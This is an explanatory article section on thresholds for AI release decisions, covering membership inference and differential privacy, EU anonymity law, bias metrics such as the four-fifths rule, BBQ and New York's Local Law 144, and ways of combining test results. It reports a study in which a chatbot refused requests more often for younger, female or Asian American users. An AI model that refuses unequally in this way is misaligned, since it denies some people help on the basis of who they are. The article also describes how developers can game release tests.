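*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC was below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record, so guessing would give 0.5. The models were small by current standards, and because the AUC is an average, it can be low even when the attack exposes a few people.

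Membership inference attacks work better on fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a smaller dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack with an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one dataset, the attack identified 19.8% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. On another, it identified 2.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.7% for the next best attack. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could create a privacy risk that the original developer's test did not cover.

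How much an attacker learns from a 2.6% true-positive rate depends on what share of the people they test were in the training data. If half were, about 96% of the attack's flags are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 was, the figure falls to about 2.5%.

### Differential privacy

An attack test can show only that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training process that limits what any attack can reveal. Developers commonly provide it by limiting how much each record can influence training and then adding random noise.

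The guarantee compares training with and without one record. For any set of possible results:

chance of a result in the set, with the record ≤ e^ε × the chance without it + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much one record can change the outcome, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Now take the set to be every result that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. The chance with the record is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the chance without it is the false-positive rate:

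true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table gives the highest possible true-positive rate, treating δ as zero.

| ε | At a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | no cap | no cap | 3.0% |

At ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 2,981. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the formula therefore limits the true-positive rate to 298%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. The guarantee also applies with the two cases swapped, which lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

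A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist attacks, because the guarantee describes the worst case. The guarantee can also protect against extraction while offering almost no protection against membership inference. Suppose a random ten-digit phone number appears in one training record. An attack on a model trained without that record has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the number in one guess. Adding the record to training at ε = 8 raises the chance to at most about 1 in 3.4 million, plus δ.

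Repetition undoes this protection. If the phone number appears in three records, the effective ε is 24 and the formula no longer gives a limit. A developer that reports ε therefore also has to specify whether the guarantee covers one passage, one document or everything about one person. Covering everything about one person is the most useful, but it requires the developer to know which passages concern the same person, which is difficult with web text.

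Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from using general patterns to infer things about people, and a guarantee about training doesn't cover what users type later.

### The European test for anonymity

The test in EU law is the risk to each person, which none of the averages above measures. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer has an incentive to claim that its finished model is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, explained when regulators should accept that claim.

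The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model, and of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, to be insignificant "for any data subject". A data subject here is any person whose data went into training. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

The Opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". An average of 0.002% wouldn't qualify if the model almost always completed the details of 20 of the people included in it. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) similarly says that a public figure's higher risk of identification could alone prevent the whole model from counting as anonymous.

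A limit on the highest rate for any person would fit the test much better, but it would still depend on which attacks the developer tried. The EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Regulators may also expect different levels of testing for a public model and one only employees can use.

Differential privacy comes closest to what the Opinion requires, because it covers every record and every attack on the trained model. The Opinion lists it among the techniques that regulators should look for, but sets no maximum ε. The strongest numerical evidence for anonymity would probably combine a low ε for each person with separate tests of the most repeated personal details. A regulator would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was insignificant.

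The developer of a model that fails this test has to comply with data-protection law and can't claim that the law doesn't apply to the model. Failing doesn't automatically make the model illegal. The GDPR covers the use of personal data in training whether or not the model passes.

#### Later guidance and proposed law

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) keep the individual test, under which the risk must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for everyone in the dataset. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person.

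An attack counts as identification only if the attacker can tell when it has worked. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but this doesn't count because they can't tell which one. The same reasoning supports measuring membership inference at a low false-positive rate, since an attacker learns little from a few correct answers among many false alarms.

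The draft also suggests a way to test whether an inference about someone comes from their own data. The tester regenerates the dataset without that person's record and repeats the inference. If the result is the same, the inference came from general patterns. For a large language model, this would mean retraining the model for each person tested, which is rarely practical.

The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR itself. Under the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, data would not count as personal for the company that holds it just because a potential recipient could identify people from it. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* criticises this proposal. The draft guidelines are stricter than the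 proposal where a transfer is likely, which matters for a developer who publishes a model's weights.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that it would keep the present definition of personal data and add an article on data in which codes replace names. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb argues that the addition would in effect narrow the definition. Both can be true, because a new article can change how regulators apply a definition without changing its wording. Negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament adopted its position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

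### Harmless pieces that combine

Information that reveals nothing about any individual on its own can reveal something when combined with other information. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000. Internal reports show that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

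KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, argue that AI systems can cause harm in this way even when every company involved obeys the law. They call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

- Each step is lawful on its own.
- The harm would not have happened without every one of the steps.
- The whole chain carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it, breaks the norms of that setting, and has a real effect on the person.

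The paper's main example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later, the survivor asks the chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits it, and the insurer's software rates them as a higher risk.

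An extraction test would find nothing wrong, because the chatbot never reproduced a training record and gave the draft only to the person it was about. A bias test of the insurer's software might also find nothing wrong, since the software used only the answers on the form.

The example may not meet the paper's own definition, as KC and colleagues partly acknowledge, because one of the steps may have been unlawful. The chatbot may have broken the GDPR's rule against using data for an incompatible purpose, or the law that protects cancer survivors may also forbid insurers from using indirect clues. KC and colleagues reply that someone reviewing a single step still wouldn't see the problem. If a step was unlawful, the example still fails the first condition, but their reply matters more for a harm test, because a test of one system can miss the harm whether or not a step was illegal.

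The paper's appendix has a less convincing version, in which the insurer's system can access the chatbot's memory. A reviewer could object to that access without looking at the rest of the chain.

*Beyond Disclosure* is a legal argument without experiments and doesn't show that compositional harm is impossible to measure. KC and colleagues leave open which combinations do the most damage. Differential privacy already accounts for compositional harm by adding the ε values of separate releases based on the same records. Eight releases with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 8. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each release alone would cap detection at 0.27%, but the eight together would not cap it. A developer can set a limit on the total ε and stop releasing before reaching it.

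That rule doesn't apply to the insurance example, where the survivor's words reach the form without added noise, but researchers have other measures for such cases. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes a study that measured how harmless contributions from several agents add up to a violation, and formal work that limits how much can leak along a chain of agents. The survey also finds that controls on individual steps are less effective against these combined leaks than against any other kind it covers. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents MemJoin, a benchmark for privacy risks that emerge across separate sessions.

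The developer could test the insurance case by having the chatbot draft the same questionnaire answers with and without the earlier conversation in its memory. Readers would guess the applicant's medical history from each draft. If they guessed cancer for 60% of the drafts written with the memory and 10% of those written without it, the drafts written with the memory would contain clues to the diagnosis, even though none named it. The developer could set a threshold for the difference between the two rates. To find out whether the clues raise anyone's premium, the developer would also need the insurer's software or a realistic substitute.

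A threshold can cover a chain of services that testers have thought of, but there are too many chains to test them all. Twenty services can form 6,840 different chains of three, before counting what users might say to each one. As a more general protection, KC and colleagues suggest that the chatbot store the setting in which a user shared something and check whether a later use is appropriate. A developer could measure how often that check fails without knowing which company will receive the information next.

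## Bias thresholds

The bias row on the invented sheet passes because its ratio of selection rates is 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80. The sheet's other thresholds are arbitrary, but 0.80 comes from American employment regulators, who adopted it in 1978.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, regulators compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. They generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

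According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The EEOC also withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring that year, but federal discrimination law still covers automated decisions, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains.

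A ratio of selection rates can mislead when a tool selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone. A tool that shortlists 99% of men and 90% of women passes with a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects women ten times as often as men. A tool that shortlists 2% of men and 1% of women fails with a ratio of 0.50, although the rates differ by only one percentage point.

The invented sheet has a more basic problem, which is that 200 people per group are too few. The model shortlisted 80 people from one group and 96 from the other. The usual method calculates the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale:

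standard error = √(1/80 − 1/200 + 1/96 − 1/200) ≈ 0.114

95% interval = 0.83 × e^(±1.96 × 0.114) ≈ 0.67 to 1.04

The true ratio could be well below the threshold, or the model could slightly favour the group that did worse in the test. The row therefore proves neither compliance nor a breach. With the same selection rates, the developer would need about 6,000 people in each group to get the whole interval above 0.80. A developer could do this with made-up CVs, but most employers who have only their own applicants could not.

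Small samples can also make a tool fail when its true selection rate is the same for both groups. With 200 people per group, the measured ratio will fall below 0.80 about 5% of the time if that rate is 44%. If it is 5%, the ratio will fall below 0.80 about 60% of the time, because only about ten people in each group will be selected.

### Error rates and the conflict between definitions

Selection rates don't show whether a tool selected the right people. Anyone who thinks fairness means treating equally qualified people alike will want to compare error rates instead, but the several kinds of error rate can conflict.

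Suppose a lender uses a tool that flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and rejects everyone it flags. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group who would default.
- **True-positive rate (TPR):** the share of those defaulters whom the tool flags.
- **False-positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who would repay whom the tool wrongly flags.
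- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged people who would default.

There is a good argument for making each of the last three equal between groups. An equal FPR means reliable borrowers in both groups run the same risk of wrongful rejection. An equal PPV means a flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups, and an equal TPR means the tool catches the same share of bad loans in each.

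In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × TPR. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, all of them among the N × (1 − p) people who would repay. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who would repay gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 0.8.

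| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Approved | 500 (50%) | 800 (80%) |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one in group B. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of approval rates is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. To pass without rejecting more people from group B, the lender would have to approve at least 140 more from group A. Even if these included all 100 people whom the tool wrongly flagged, the other 40 would default.

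Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The software's developer replied that its scores were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

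*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend in every group. If scores are calibrated, the average score among people who reoffend and the average among people who don't can't both be equal across groups, unless the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

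These results rule out exact equality, but a threshold usually allows some difference. If the base rates in the lending example were 50% and 45%, the false-positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, and the approval ratio would be 0.91. The tool could then pass both the four-fifths rule and a rule that error rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. When base rates are far apart, someone has to choose which definition matters most, and therefore who bears the errors, and more data won't settle that choice. The base rates may themselves reflect past unfairness. An arrest record, for example, depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

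### BBQ

The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no applicants or base rates, so its system card is more likely to report scores on a set of questions. A common choice is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item mentions a grandfather and his grandson and asks which of them struggled with a phone. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. The other version adds the answer, which may contradict the stereotype. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information, and whether it ignores information that contradicts them.

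In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give BBQ scores for their Apertus models, a fully open Swiss family, and for three other open models. Higher scores are better, and the number before B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | BBQ score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 65.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 67.6% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 68.6% |
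| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 75.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 80.5% |

BBQ still separates these models, at least at the extremes. With about 58,000 questions, the sampling error would normally be less than half a point. But Parrish and colleagues generated the questions from a few hundred templates, so in the worst case the error could approach 5 points, too much to rank the three models that scored between 72% and 76%. The table also doesn't show whether BBQ can separate the strongest proprietary models, whose scores may be close together near the top.

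Overall accuracy would be a poor basis for a bias threshold anyway. A model that answered "can't tell" to everything would score only 50%, because half the questions are ambiguous, but it would never express a stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score for the ambiguous questions:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of wrong answers that match the stereotype − 1)

Two models can both answer 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly and still have different bias scores. The score is 20% if all of a model's mistakes match the stereotype, and zero if only half do. A disclosure that reports only accuracy would not show this difference.

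Xu and colleagues used BBQ and ToxiGen (a test of toxic language towards minority groups) to guide their safety training, and held out most of their other safety tests. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the 70B model improved by 11.9 points on BBQ and 24.3 points on ToxiGen, but it got worse on a held-out multilingual toxicity test, from 3.7% to 7.0%. Toxicity isn't the same as bias, so this doesn't prove that the BBQ improvement is superficial, but improvement on a bias test that hadn't guided training would be better evidence of lower bias.

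### Whether to fix a number at all

The case for a fixed threshold is that everyone knows in advance what counts as a pass. A regulator can act on a ratio of 0.70 without proving intent, and a developer can't choose a favorable definition of fairness after seeing the results. Developers can still game a fixed threshold to some extent, for instance by training several equally accurate models and releasing the one that happens to pass.

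Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* against prescribing outcomes for general-purpose models, and give the 80% ratio as an example of what to avoid. They argue that fairness depends on context, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. The same model may summarise patient records, help students and rank job applicants, and the groups affected and the consequences of a mistake differ with each use.

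Removing bias for one use can also make a model less useful for another. A model that has learned never to produce racist language may be unable to help find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. Researchers don't yet understand how choices made in training affect fairness in the products that other companies build, so a model's passing a bias test is weak evidence that those products are fair.

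Raman, Shen and colleagues would require processes instead. Companies that supply models would study how their training decisions affect bias and disclose who builds on their models. This matters because, if many organisations use the same model, they could all turn down the same person, whether for a job, a university place or a flat. Companies that build products would disclose who their users are, how the product personalises its answers and what people use it for. They would also test the product before and after release, on both real and artificial data, and let outsiders run some of the tests.

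The argument is convincing for the model itself. The invented sheet's 0.83 describes one hiring task, and other tasks may give different figures. Many harms have no selection rate. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection, while stereotyping also occurs in everyday conversations.

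But the argument is much weaker for a finished product. A company that sells a CV-screening tool knows what the tool is for, so lack of context doesn't justify exempting the tool from a fixed threshold. Raman, Shen and colleagues also concede that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, and they want regulation to require disclosures that market pressure won't produce.

### New York City's Local Law 144

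Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, the same ratio the four-fifths rule uses, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to act on the result.

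For tools that score candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, argues that the measure can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't account for the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top ten won't interview any women.

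#### Compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing ignored the law or had nothing to report.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.80. Those ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 each. If 4% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about 70% of reports that size will contain at least one. A law that required every ratio to be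 at least 0.80 would therefore need to allow for chance, especially in small groups.

The published ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. On the invented sheet, suppose 20 more people applied without stating their group. If they all belonged to the group with the lower rate and the model rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 80/220, or 36%, and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.76. In the real audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.80 on this extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

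Some audits had little connection to the tool in use. The city lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies, so the audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. One audit used scores from a random-number generator. The law set no pass mark, so companies supplied their own verdicts. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

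#### Official reviews

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

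The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under a new commissioner.

These are mostly enforcement failures. A pass mark wouldn't have prevented them, because an employer that publishes no audit has no ratio to compare with the mark. But the failures weaken the case for relying on disclosure, because companies controlled much of what outsiders could see.

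In December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise discrimination claims based on a practice's effect, even without intent. An employer can defend a tool with an unequal effect by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and that no alternative with a less discriminatory effect would work. Illinois has banned discriminatory effects from AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A rejected applicant in New York could now cite a low published ratio in a lawsuit. This gives employers a reason to fix their tools, but also to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover them.

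## Combining the three categories into one verdict

The invented sheet has three rows but the developer publishes one verdict, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the rows. The sheet requires every row to pass. Pooling the results into one score and comparing it with a single threshold would instead let a good result in one category offset a bad one in another.

### How pooling hides failures

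Suppose the model had given 50 unsafe answers to the 1,000 misuse prompts. Its violation rate would be 5%, five times the threshold. A developer who pooled these prompts with the 10,000 extraction attempts, none of which succeeded, could report 50 failures in 11,000 trials, or 0.45%. The pooled rate falls below the threshold because extraction attempts are easy to run and the developer ran ten times as many of them.

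AILuminate's overall grade also pools responses from all 12 hazard categories. Ghosh and colleagues intend it for non-experts with questions such as "Should I release this system?" If the categories are equal in size, a chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 1.2% of weapons prompts and to no others has an overall unsafe rate of 1.2% / 12 = 0.1% and earns the top grade, Excellent. If weapons prompts made up only 2% of the test, the chatbot could give unsafe answers to 5% of them and still earn that grade.

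AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, which helps a buyer see where the failures are. The chatbot would get Very Good for weapons and Excellent for the other eleven hazards. Very Good is a mild warning, though, because every grade below Excellent is relative to a reference model. In MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, a report on an older OpenAI model, Very Good for weapons covers rates up to 12.2%. That limit is half the reference's rate, so the judge models must have flagged about 24% of the reference's answers to weapons prompts. Some of those were probably false alarms, but a developer still can't tell from the grade whether 1.2% is acceptable for weapons.

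The separate grades also have gaps. AILuminate files each unsafe answer under the category of the prompt, so if a prompt about defamation leads the model to give advice on committing fraud, the answer counts as defamation. Version 1.0 doesn't test for bias.

Giving worse harms more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each weapons answer counted ten times as much as any other, a chatbot with a weapons rate of 0.2% and no other failures would score 10 × 0.2% / 21, or just under 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses the same problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. A good average can hide errors such as misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, so Lonkar proposes separate limits on critical errors that apply however good the average is.

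Another option is to take the worst result instead of the average, but the outcome depends on the stage at which this is done. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assembling evidence under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The tool's worst-case setting takes the lowest score for each test item and then averages those scores. If the lowest score is 0 for one item in 100 and 100 for the rest, the worst-case result is 99.

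The same tool can combine a safety score s with a capability score c, using a weight w that the user sets on a dashboard:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 when w is 0 and 60 when w is 0.5. The user can therefore change the result by changing w, without new evidence about the model.

Taking the worst category's score as the overall result avoids these problems if the categories share a scale, but it makes the uncertainty harder to calculate. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) warns that a standard method fails when two components tie for the lowest score.

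### Requiring every test to pass

Requiring a model to pass every test, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, prevents a good result in one category from hiding a bad result in another. It also limits the chance that a model over any threshold passes overall. Suppose that in each category, a model over the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. A model over the misuse threshold must pass the misuse test to pass overall, so its chance of a false pass overall is also at most 5%, however many other tests there are and whether or not their results are related.

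The rule needs no correction for the number of tests. A correction is necessary when any one success is enough, because each additional test then raises the chance of a false positive. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) gives the example of a drug that counts as effective if it succeeds on any of 10 measures. With a 2.5% chance of error on each measure, a useless drug has about a 22% chance of succeeding on at least one.

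The 5% limit depends on every test being valid, because each harm category has its own question. If the judge model misses most unsafe answers, a model over the misuse threshold could pass far more than 5% of the time, and a stricter confidence level won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes a different case, in which several tests address the same question and only one has to be valid.

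The limit also applies only to a single model chosen before the test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer who tests 100 slightly harmful versions and releases any that passes. Each version had at most a 5% chance of passing, but the developer released one in 97.5% of trials.

#### The cost to acceptable models

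Requiring a model to pass every test causes more acceptable models to fail. If an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance is higher if the results tend to rise and fall together, but a developer can't count on that.

A developer can use more data to reduce the chance that an acceptable model fails any of the 20 tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on testing product changes, adjusts only the false-fail rate of each test. A false-fail rate of at most 10% / 20 = 0.5% per test gives an acceptable model at least a 90% chance of passing all 20.

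Passing every category may take less data than it seems. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 0.2% in each of 20 categories, and the upper confidence bound must be below 1% in each. The model has about a 34% chance of passing all 20 with 1,000 prompts per category, and over 99% with 2,000. A model closer to the threshold would need many more prompts.

Small test sets can make the rule almost impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, requiring a new version to be at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the old one on any digit. In one experiment, all the new versions failed, even though they averaged about 95.5% accuracy and the old one had 94.8%. The researchers had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Their general formula gives a margin of error of about 41 percentage points for that few images, so we can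 conclude almost nothing about the networks from the failures.

Requiring every category to pass also sets no fixed limit on total harm. If society accepts up to $10 million of added harm in each category, a model can pass while adding up to $30 million across three categories or $120 million across twelve. A developer could raise the allowed total by splitting one category into several and giving each its own $10 million limit. Where harms are measured in the same unit, the total can have its own threshold, which the model must also pass.

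### Pressure to weaken the rule

Collecting more data is expensive and slow, and a developer whose model keeps failing has cheaper ways to raise its chance of passing without changing the model. Dropping 10 of the 20 tests raises that chance from 12% to 35%. Keeping all 20 but loosening the thresholds until the model has a 99% chance of passing each one raises it to 82%. A developer who sincerely believes the model is acceptable will see these changes as correcting an unreasonable test, and will sometimes be right. The EU's "do no significant harm" rule, which also requires every criterion to be met, came under similar pressure before the European Commission dropped some chemical criteria.

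Reversing the burden of proof does even more damage. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model with 32 categories, one of which was slightly worse than allowed. They released it in 99.7% of trials when the rule was to release unless a test detected harm, in 2.6% when they required evidence that every category was acceptable, and in 41% when they simply compared each measured score with its threshold, as the invented sheet does.

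The first rule also makes a false pass more likely as a developer adds categories, even though the testing appears more thorough. To avoid false alarms, testers who look for harm in 32 places demand stronger evidence in each, which makes harm in any one of them harder to detect. With a single category, the rule released the harmful model in 92.7% of trials.

Pooling creates a different pressure, because developers will work on whatever raises the score most cheaply. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a game in which a benchmark's designer chooses the weights and a developer decides what to improve. For a single indicator, the best weight is:

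weight = social value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Improvability is how much the indicator responds to the developer's spending, and risk aversion is how much the developer dislikes uncertain returns. If the noise term is nine times the improvability, the indicator should get only a tenth of the weight its social value suggests.

The formula is sensible for deciding what to reward, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to release a model, because indicators of rare catastrophes are likely to be noisy and would get little weight. Haupt and colleagues apply it to tests of general ability, where nobody expects a high score to certify safety.

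### When improving one category worsens another

So far, the categories have been separate, but a change that improves one result can worsen another.

Differential privacy is a well-documented example. The noise it adds can drown out a pattern shared by 500 records, but a pattern shared by 50,000 usually survives because all those records push the model in the same direction. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy fell most for under-represented groups. One of the paper's models, a gender classifier, was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and differential privacy widened the gap. These models were much smaller than current language models, so the size of the effect may differ, but a developer who lowers ε should repeat the bias tests.

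A model can also refuse some users more often than others. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, invented biographies of its users. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was younger, female or Asian American. The study shows that a model can have a low violation rate and still treat users unequally, and a test of CV screening wouldn't detect that inequality. It doesn't show that stricter refusals widen the gap, because it didn't compare stricter and looser versions of a model.

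The misuse and bias rows overlap because a single misuse rate can hide which groups suffer most of the harm. In 2024, two American nonprofits, CDT and Data & Society, commented on draft US guidance that covered misuse but excluded bias. They pointed out that abuse involving fake intimate images disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and warned that tools for detecting these images might work badly for LGBTQ+ people. They also cited research showing that automated filters for training data often disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people.

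Monitoring for misuse conflicts with privacy more directly. A company can't recognise an attacker who spreads a project over fifty conversations unless it keeps some record of those conversations. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept logs of developers' use of its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and these could include prompts and responses. Such logs can help prevent attacks, but they can also leak. The invented sheet wouldn't show this risk, because its privacy row covers only training text and would stay at zero however many conversations the company stored.

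Because of these trade-offs, all the results have to come from the same version of the model, with the same safeguards. Otherwise a developer could pass the privacy test with a version trained with strong differential privacy and the bias test with a version trained without it, even though no single version had passed both.

### Whether different harms can share a scale

Combining harms into one score requires deciding how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), which scores AI agents' behaviour, deducts 0.15 for a low-severity violation and 0.30 for a high-severity one. Two low-severity violations therefore lower the score as much as one high-severity violation. That may be adequate for comparing agents, but it would be absurd if the high-severity violation led to somebody's death.

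The best argument for a common scale is that people already weigh deaths against money. Governments put a monetary value on preventing a death when they decide whether to make a road safer. The limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion in the California and New York laws would imply about $20 million per casualty if taken as an exchange rate. Legislators probably didn't intend to set a rate, but a developer choosing between two safeguards may need one. The choice will give some harms priority over others even if the developer doesn't write a rate down.

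Adding up losses works reasonably well for fraud and ransomware attacks, whose costs are mostly financial. A leaked record is harder to price. A home address is harmless to most people but may be life-threatening to someone hiding from a violent former partner, so an average cost per record misses the cases that matter most.

A skewed hiring rate fits even less well into a total. Suppose a biased tool causes ten jobs to go to men instead of equally qualified women. The same number of people have jobs and total wages are unchanged, so a sum of financial losses could be zero. Yet ten women were denied jobs for no good reason. The harm is in how the tool distributed the jobs, which a total can't show.

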